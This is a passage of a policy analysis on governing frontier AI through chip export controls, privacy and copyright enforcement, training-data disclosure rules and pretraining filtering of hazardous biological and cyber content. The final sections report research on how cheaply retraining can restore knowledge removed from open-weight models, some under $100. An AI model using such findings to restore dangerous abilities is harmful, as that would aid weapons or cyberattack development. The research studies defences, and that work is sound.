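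A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The bureau considers the risk of smuggling or diversion higher there, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

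The rule also tightens checks earlier in the supply chain. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The bureau has removed some ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer comes from a country subject to licensing rules. Otherwise, a company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them.

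### How much computing power the threshold allows

TPP measures a chip's maximum speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The adjustment stops a chip from scoring higher just because it does simpler sums. The same H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same result. The threshold therefore equals:

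12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

About 333 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, each with a TPP of about 36,000, are enough to reach the threshold. Renting 760 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million a year, well below the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for the workloads that Heim and colleagues had in mind. Counted in 16-bit operations, the 10²⁰ operations a second in the September 2024 proposal is more than a hundred times the threshold.

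A customer just below the threshold could perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second at full speed. Real training runs don't reach full speed. At 40%, the customer would have 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the time needed would be:

- 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little over a year
- 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about ten and a half years

The threshold is therefore low enough to make a frontier training run impractical without a licence. It is less strict for developers that train with 8-bit arithmetic, as some already do for large models. At the same share of full speed, 8-bit training would take about six months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁶. Better algorithms would make the threshold less strict still, because the model that 10²⁵ FLOP can produce becomes more capable every year.

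The bureau also wants to limit the running of advanced models, but the threshold restricts this less. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, or about 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations for a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1. Chips usually run far below full speed when generating text, but even at 10% of full speed, the same 760 H100s could produce about 90,000 tokens a second, enough to serve 3,000 people at once at 30 tokens a second each. A Chinese developer could therefore offer a substantial service abroad without anyone needing a licence.

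TPP measures how fast the chips are, whereas the EU and Californian thresholds count the total operations in a training run. The rule is easy to apply because an operator can work out the TPP before the customer does anything. But the TPP is the same regardless of how long the chips are rented. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one who rents 700 for three years does not, even though the second could do more than a hundred times as much computing.

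### The first weeks under the rule

Suppliers reacted quickly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled by early December. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold.

These reactions came long before the February deadline, and some of the lost business may return once operators have licences. But they suggest that a rule on sellers can change behaviour within days when the seller is large and fears the penalties, and that the rule may also block harmless customers. A seller unsure which orders are safe will find it easier to stop shipping to a whole region than to investigate every buyer.

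It is less clear whether the rule will slow Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis expects they may move their training to China and keep running models abroad. By its count, more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has already reached the country. That is roughly 1,500 times the power drawn by the 760 H100s allowed under the threshold, which use about one megawatt with their servers.

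### Foreign rivals, not unsafe systems

The United States wrote this rule to slow down its rivals. Its reasons include concerns about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which AI safety researchers share, but whether the rule applies depends on where a company has its headquarters. The table shows how the remote-access clause would apply to four imaginary customers.

| Customer | Does anyone need a licence under the clause? |
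|---|---|
| An American developer training the most capable model yet built, in Texas | No |
| A French developer renting 50,000 H100s in Norway to train a model that can write attack software | No |
| A Chinese hospital group renting 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model that reads X-rays | Yes |
| A Chinese shop renting 1,000 H100s in Norway only to recommend products | No, if it meets the reporting conditions |

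Because the clause applies to exports and transfers abroad, it also doesn't seem to cover a US data centre that buys its chips domestically and rents them to a Chinese company. The identity check proposed in 2024 would have covered that customer. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House, would extend export controls to remote access and might close the gap.

A government that wanted to stop unsafe systems could reuse much of the export control system, including the duty to investigate customers, the treatment of linked sites and the continuing checks after a sale. But it would need to cover customers from every country, including its own, and require sellers to check the training run as well as the company's address. That would probably take a new law, because American export law concerns what leaves the country.

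### Trade secrets, moving abroad and developers that own their chips

Developers may object that providers would learn their secrets. Heim and colleagues answer that providers already know the most useful facts, such as the customer's identity and total compute. This answer is convincing for record keeping and basic verification, but not for checks on training data or safety tests. Even total compute can be sensitive, because a rival could learn from the size of a training run how ambitious the next model will be. Google, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it. The law could require providers to keep these records away from staff who build the provider's own models, and to send them only to the regulator.

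The paper accepts more of the objection that customers will move abroad. It says that its plan depends on adoption by many countries, and that foreign governments may avoid American cloud companies that have to monitor customers. Putting the duty on chips avoids part of this problem, because a customer who leaves an American cloud company for a Malaysian one is still using American chips, and the United States can still set conditions on them. That advantage will last only as long as other chips are much worse or much harder to get. Setting conditions on chips also creates friction with other governments. The bureau has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, and China has warned of countermeasures.

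A cloud company that has to refuse dangerous customers could also use that power against a competitor. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their plan covers only the largest providers and customers, but the largest customers are the ones that compete with cloud providers such as Google and Microsoft. If only a regulator can order a cut-off, the provider has much less opportunity to abuse the rule.

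The hardest case is a provider that is also a developer. Heim and colleagues would define compute providers broadly enough that a company couldn't escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. That closes the legal gap, but when Meta trains a model in its own data centre, no independent provider checks its figures. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting by AI companies may not be reliable, and that concern applies here too.

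Chip sellers can partly fill this role. If a seller has delivered 100,000 H100s to a developer, officials can calculate that the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40% of full speed. A developer that claimed to have done more would be wrong, and one that reported a hundredth as much would have to explain how it had used the remaining capacity. Officials would need the right to inspect a developer's records and data centres to find out what it had trained on its own machines.

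## Applying privacy and copyright law to training data

A cloud provider can count the chips a developer uses, but it usually can't see the training data. Privacy regulators and copyright owners have legal grounds to ask about that data, and some can make a developer stop using it, pay for it or delete it. Since 2023, they have taken action against OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others. Some campaigners hope such actions will slow developers down.

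### Legitimate interest under EU privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a company process personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and processing includes collecting data and training models on it. Consent is one basis, but a developer that copies billions of web pages can't ask everyone who appears in them. Developers therefore often rely on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons justify the effect on the people concerned.

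In September 2024 the Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, how this basis applies to AI. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers with a test in three steps:

1. The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify.
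2. The processing must be necessary. A developer fails this step if it could reach the same goal without personal data or in a less intrusive way.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the developer's interest. Regulators consider how private the data are, how much the developer collects, and whether people could reasonably expect this use.

A developer that wants to copy a public forum where people discuss their debts would probably pass the first step. At the second, a regulator could ask why the developer needs the usernames. At the third, the regulator could object that people who wrote about their debts ten years ago did not expect a company to train AI on their posts. The developer could improve its chances by replacing real names with fake ones, skipping websites whose owners object to copying, or letting people opt out before training starts.

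Under the opinion, regulators assessing the consequences of processing may also consider whether the developer has tried to prevent misuse of the model, for example with controls that limit deepfakes, phishing and manipulative AI agents. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore find it harder to justify its use of training data. But this is only one optional factor in the third step, and it does not apply to a model trained without personal data, however dangerous that model is.

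If a developer fails the test, regulators can fine it, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If those data cannot be erased separately, regulators can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model. Any such order must be proportionate. Regulators can consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

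A developer may be able to keep an unlawfully trained model by making it anonymous, which means leaving only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it. If the developer can also show that running the model involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training broke the law. Making the model anonymous would not reduce its ability to write attack software.

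### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT suffered a data breach. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT unavailable there. Garante Privacy's later decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), states that the regulator was also worried that ChatGPT made false statements about real people and had no age check.

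The regulator soon offered terms. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) gave the company until 30 April to make several changes:

- OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about how it used personal data, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT.
- It could no longer claim that its contract with users justified training on their data, and had to rely on consent or legitimate interest.
- It had to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have them erased if correction was technically impossible.
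- It had to give people, including non-users, an easy way to object to the use of their data for training.
- It had to ask users their age immediately, and introduce a proper age check by the end of September.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI agreed to give users more transparency and more rights, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's changes, which included an online opt-out form and a longer privacy policy, applied across Europe. The regulator did not ask for any change to what the model could do. *At the speed of AI*, a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, points out that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had collected its existing training data lawfully or would delete it on request.

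After further investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that the company had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had failed to report the breach, and had not run an information campaign that the regulator had ordered in 2023. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*) and argued that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period (Dataconomy, *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT*, 2024). That would put its Italian revenue below €1 million, so leaving the country would have cost OpenAI less than the fine.

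OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's main trial court, annulled the decision. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had begun formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court disagreed because the Garante had not made a final decision by then and should have sent the case to Ireland.

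The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the remaining questions. A developer can therefore change its regulator during a case by opening an office, and the firm advises AI companies to treat their choice of European base, and how quickly they get it recognised, as a way to manage legal risk.

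The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR decision about the period when companies first released generative AI to the public. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but none had issued a final decision by March 2026. The emergency order changed OpenAI's practices within a month. The fine took another eighteen months to impose, and a court then annulled it.

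### Training on social media posts

Meta planned in 2024 to train its models on public posts that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram. It agreed in June to pause the plan in the EU after discussions with the Irish regulator. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta used the pause to write clearer notices, make it easier to object, remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. It began training on the posts in May 2025.

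Brazil's data protection authority acted more forcefully, ordering Meta on 2 July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data or be fined 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. It objected that Meta had told users too little, had made it hard to opt out, and would use children's data. Meta switched off some of its AI features in Brazil. The authority lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta promised to notify users, simplify the opt-out form, and exclude under-18s' data for the time being.

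A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's European training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the planned start. In a preliminary assessment, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive alternative that would work as well. It gave Meta credit for using only public posts, announcing its plans and letting users object. The changes Meta had made during the pause therefore helped it to go ahead with the training.

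The Irish regulator also went to court in August 2024 to stop X, Elon Musk's social network, from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop this use permanently, and the case ended within weeks. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no lead regulator had previously used such powers against AI training.

These actions restricted the use of particular posts but did not stop the companies from developing models with other data. Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, while the eleven-month European pause and the Brazilian order were both in force. It released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, before it began training on European posts. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025.

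### The EU's proposed amendments

European governments want to make legitimate interest a more secure legal basis for AI training. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents that position as a simplification of the rules.

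*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the main provision, a new Article 88bis of the GDPR, which would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Developers often make this argument already, but its legal status is disputed. Sensitive data, such as medical information, would be allowed in a training set only if it was included incidentally. A developer that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from other companies.

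EU governments would keep the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But they would add a rule that pseudonymised data, which has codes or other substitutes in place of names, is not personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people it describes. A developer might therefore be able to buy pseudonymised records and train on them without the GDPR applying.

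Observers disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, calls it "digital expropriation" and says that AI companies' profits would generally outweigh people's rights. It also says that the safeguards named in the article, such as the right to object, already apply. Cornelißen thinks that regulators would still have to weigh the company's interests against those of the people concerned, because legitimate interest itself requires this balancing. If so, the article would mainly protect developers from the claim that AI training can't be a legitimate interest at all. Regulators could still object to a particular dataset, but they would probably have less leverage to make a developer wait.

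The text is not yet law. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament aims to settle its position in February 2027 and will then have to negotiate with EU governments. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described Parliament's political groups as still far apart in early October.

### Model deletion in the United States

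The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on a law against unfair and deceptive business practices and another that protects children's data. Since 2019 it has used both to make companies delete algorithms or models as well as data.

| Company | Year | What it did with the data | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Collected Facebook users' data under false pretences | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
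| Everalbum | 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about facial recognition and about deleting their photos | The photos of former users and the facial recognition models |
| WW International | 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms built with them |
| Ring | 2023 | Let staff and contractors view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | The videos it had reviewed unlawfully and the models derived from them |
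| Rite Aid | 2023 | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as suspected thieves | The images and the models built with them |

Deletion is a stronger remedy than a small fine because it takes away what the company gained from the violation. Everalbum could not pay a penalty and keep selling its facial recognition. But these companies had specialised models, trained largely on the data in question. Most of them agreed to the orders in a settlement, and Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt, did not contest its order. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a large developer that contested deletion.

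The FTC would first have to show that a frontier developer had broken the law. That is easiest if the company lied to its own users, for example by promising not to train on their conversations and then doing so. Copying public web pages breaks no promise to the people who appear in them, so the FTC would probably have to argue that the practice was unfair. It would then need to prove that the copying caused a substantial injury, that people could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. A developer whose model has hundreds of millions of users could point to large benefits.

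Proportionality would be another obstacle. If 10 billion of the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had come from unlawfully collected messages, they would be less than 0.07% of its training data. The developer would argue that removing those messages from the dataset and paying a fine would be enough. Removing their influence from the finished model is harder, because training mixes the effects of all the data in the same parameters. Researchers are developing methods to make a model "unlearn" particular examples, but the surest solution is to train a new model without them.

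If a court ordered a developer to delete a model, the developer could train a replacement. Repeating the Llama run without the unlawful data would take about 69 days on 16,000 chips and cost about $53 million, at $2 an hour for each chip. If the order came a year later and algorithms had improved sixfold, the same result might cost about $9 million. The new model would have almost the same abilities as the old one, because only a tiny part of its training data would differ.

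A deletion order also can't recall copies of an open-weight model, such as Llama, that people have already downloaded. A developer that keeps its parameters private would have fewer copies to destroy, but it might have used the old model to write training examples for a new one. The FTC would then have to decide whether the new model was also derived from the unlawful data. Including such models would make deletion much more expensive, and perhaps harder to defend as proportionate.

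The FTC could therefore try to apply model deletion to a frontier model, but it would probably succeed only if the developer had seriously misused its own customers' data. Political support also matters. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for reviewing earlier FTC orders and removing any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

### Copyright rulings on AI training

When copyright owners sue American developers for copying works into a training set, the developers usually answer that the copying is "fair use". To decide, courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the original. EU law lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out.

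The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in an AI case sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on the short case summaries in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, because ROSS had used the summaries to build a rival product. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), so a developer of a general chatbot can argue that the ruling does not apply.

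In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in copyright cases about generative AI. In a case authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use because training turned them into something very different. He also held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them for this purpose. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and stored them in a permanent library, which he held was not fair use.

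Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against another group of authors, for the narrower reason that they had not produced enough evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing writing. Authors with better evidence could therefore win a similar case.

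Some copyright owners want remedies beyond money. American law allows a court to order the destruction of unlawful copies and the equipment used to make them. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, it asked for the company's GPT models to be destroyed. That lawsuit, now combined with others by authors and news publishers, was still pending in November 2026.

Such a remedy may depend on whether the model counts as a copy. In November 2025, first-instance courts in London and Munich disagreed on this. The London court held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs. The Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, because they could reproduce them almost word for word. Under the Munich reasoning, a developer might keep its model from counting as a copy by preventing it from memorising individual works, much as it could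 escape the GDPR by making the model anonymous. The developer could make either change without removing a dangerous skill from the model.

### What Anthropic's settlement deters

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but it could keep its models.

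The sum was large partly because American copyright law allows fixed damages even when an author can't prove a financial loss. The usual minimum is $750 per work, and the maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000. For 480,000 books, a jury could have awarded between $360 million and $72 billion. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that people may not find it worthwhile to sue over a harm that is small for each of them, even if the total is large. Fixed damages reduce that problem for authors, but most people whose personal data are in a training set have no comparable claim.

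Anthropic could afford the $1.5 billion settlement. It raised $13 billion from investors in the same month that it agreed to pay. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on compute, so the settlement equaled about two weeks of that spending. But the payment was also more than three times what Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2023, and a smaller developer might not have survived it.

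A developer decides whether to use pirated books by comparing the likely penalty with the cost of lawful copies. If a second-hand book costs $20 to buy and scan, the settlement cost 150 times as much per book. That is a strong reason not to download pirated books, but not a reason to stop training, because Alsup had ruled that training on purchased books was lawful. According to the court record, Anthropic had grown wary of pirated copies for legal reasons before the authors sued, and had spent millions of dollars on printed books, which it cut apart and scanned.

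Other developers have bought licences. In 2024, OpenAI signed an agreement with News Corp that could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. Such payments raise the cost of training, and rich companies can afford them much more easily than start-ups can. Copyright law may therefore reduce the number of developers, which would make the remaining ones easier to supervise. However, those would include the companies with the most money to spend on powerful models.

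### What developers have to disclose

The EU and California also require developers to describe their training data publicly. Since August 2025, developers that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training content, using a European Commission template. For models that were already on the market, developers have until August 2027 to publish the summary. California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022.

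| Information | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most content | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Broad ranges or estimates |
| Rights | Steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs | Whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
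| Other content | Use of customers' data and synthetic data, and steps taken to remove illegal content | Types of data, dates of collection, cleaning methods and use of synthetic data |

Under the European template, a large developer has to list the top 10% of the domains it copied from, ranked by the amount of content. A newspaper can use the list to find out whether a developer copied from its website, although the summary doesn't name individual articles. The highest category for the amount of text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". The 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 would fall into the same category as a dataset ten times as large, so outsiders can't use the summary to estimate training compute.

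California's law, AB 2013, lets developers be vaguer. In response to it, OpenAI and Anthropic published documents that describe broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and user data, instead of naming individual datasets. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. The law exempts systems that developers build for national security and supply only to the federal government.

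Neither law addresses which dangerous skills a model might learn from the data. A summary could state that a model was trained on scientific papers and public code without showing whether these included virus research or working attack software. An expert might notice an unusual source, such as a database of DNA sequences, and ask the developer about it. But most large models are trained on similar material, so the published summaries are more useful to copyright lawyers than to people trying to identify dangerous models.

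### Whether any of this made models less dangerous

There is no good evidence that any of these actions removed a dangerous ability from a model. They changed which books Anthropic used and whether X could use Europeans' posts. They delayed Meta's European training, raised the price of some data, and kept ChatGPT out of Italy for four weeks. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer its next model for images and text in the EU because it found the regulations too unpredictable. This delayed Europeans' access to a model that people elsewhere could use or misuse.

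Excluding the disputed data could have a small effect on what a frontier model can do. A model trained without Brazilian social media posts, for example, might know less about Brazilian slang or local politics. Nobody seems to have measured the effect by training two otherwise identical frontier models, one with the disputed data and one without. A large effect on dangerous abilities is unlikely, because a model can learn chemistry or programming from textbooks, scientific papers and code that contain little personal information. Many of these works are free to use, or their owners will sell a licence. Reinforcement learning may also add skills without copyrighted text.

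A 2025 experiment gives some idea of what a developer could do under much stricter copyright rules. Researchers led by Nikhil Kandpal assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, and used it to train two language models with seven billion parameters each. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama models of the same size, which were trained with a similar amount of compute but on unlicensed text. Both models were small and far from the frontier in 2025. The larger of the two training runs used only two trillion tokens, so a frontier developer restricted to such text might run out of data, at least until it bought licences or generated more text. A duty to get permission for every work could therefore slow frontier developers, but the American rulings on generative AI have not imposed one so far.

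The best argument for using these laws anyway is that they can force developers to disclose internal records. Lawsuits can compel a developer to hand over documents, and Alsup's ruling described in detail how Anthropic had collected its books. A public summary would probably not have revealed as much. If a model later caused harm, investigators could use such records to find out what data it was trained on and who had approved that data. Privacy regulators can also demand documents without a lawsuit. However, courts often keep commercially sensitive evidence secret, so a government AI safety agency may need its own right to see it.

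Delay could also help in an emergency. The Garante took ten days to respond to the ChatGPT breach, and OpenAI complied almost at once. The Garante has since blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The Rome ruling did not end this power. ADVANT Nctm explains that national regulators can still take urgent measures when another country's regulator is in charge of the case. If a company released a dangerous model that also mishandled personal data, a privacy regulator might be able to block it in one country while the government prepared a more suitable response. The regulator could act only on a genuine privacy violation, and the developer could continue to run the model elsewhere.

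Legal precedent may be the most lasting benefit. Under the FTC's orders and the EDPB's opinion, a company can lose a model because of how it trained it. Lawmakers who wanted to give an AI safety agency the power to order deletion could borrow the wording of the FTC's orders and learn from the difficulties with copies and successor models. But precedents can also help developers. Alsup's ruling gave them a strong argument that training on purchased books is legal, and the Cologne court accepted that Meta could train on public posts without consent. Both rulings make it harder to use the same laws to stop a more dangerous model later.

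## Restricting training data that gives models dangerous abilities

A rule on hazardous data would protect the public by keeping out of training the material that teaches a model to help with, for example, a biological weapon. It is aimed more directly at danger than other data rules, such as privacy and copyright law, which protect the people a text describes and the people who wrote it. To comply, a developer would have to define the hazardous material, find it in its corpus (the full collection of training documents), remove it, and test whether the finished model lacks the dangerous ability. Whoever holds the material could also restrict access, so that most developers never get it. Researchers have tried most of these steps since 2025, mainly with biology.

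### Defining the material

Publishing a test of whether a model can help build a weapon would itself be dangerous, so researchers use substitute tests. A common one is WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about topics close to bioweapons, leaving out anything directly harmful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep this knowledge out of a model. They did not try to decide where a real rule should draw the line, and they expect any line to leave ambiguous cases that people can exploit.

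Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without damaging a model's knowledge of biology. Medicine is about as hard to separate from biology as dangerous biology is from the rest of the field.

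All three definitions classify documents by topic, which Rathi and Radford admit is only a proxy, since a document on a forbidden subject may add little to a model's dangerous abilities and other documents may add a lot. Genetic and protein data are easier to sort because databases already label each sequence with the organism it came from. A rule could name groups of viruses, and developers could use the labels to find their sequences.

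### Finding and removing it

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. A program first checked every document against a list of specialist terms and approved any with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the main training documents passed. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, could then read the rest and pick out those that were about the topic. This second stage took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

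The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/400 of the EU's threshold. For the strictest version, they skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document the word list had caught. This removed about 8% of the documents from the main training stage and 9% from a shorter final one.

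The unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. Guessing at random gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so the raw score is weak evidence that the model knows biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder test. They showed no overall loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

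Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect: the model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of its advantage over guessing. Scores for prose, code, mathematics and ordinary science did not fall significantly. The two experiments used different models, tests and thresholds for removing data, so they do not show which filter was better.

Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens from training data instead of whole documents. A document filter has to keep or discard all of a news story about a war, even if only one paragraph is about a disease. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical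 exam questions, while their biology scores fell slightly.

### Teaching the model what it missed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, including on material the developer removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 rounds of retraining on about 300 million tokens. Models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the suppression, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

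Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had the right text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the larger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless, and assembling truly dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise.

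Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the data are public. Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Restoring the lost performance took more compute for larger models, but cost less than $80 even for the largest.

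A developer can make retraining harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. At one billion parameters, retraining the model to match an unfiltered one would take over 20 times as much medical text as it would after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the cost of an attack, a $100 attack would cost $2,000, which would deter a curious teenager but not a well-funded terrorist group.

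Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data weakened the targeted abilities more in larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues. This is encouraging for a rule on frontier developers, but the largest model in these public experiments had 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

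### What Moonshot's cuts did to hacking ability

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried something similar on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has open weights and about 3 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, and a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

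Moonshot had not set out to teach its model to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company thinks the ability came partly from security content mixed into general training data and partly from security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. This doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

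Most of the ability therefore seems to have come from general programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code and work out how it behaves in situations the programmer overlooked. Learning to fix ordinary bugs develops the same skill. Facts about a particular virus, by contrast, appear in relatively few documents, and a model is unlikely to work them out from the rest of its training data.

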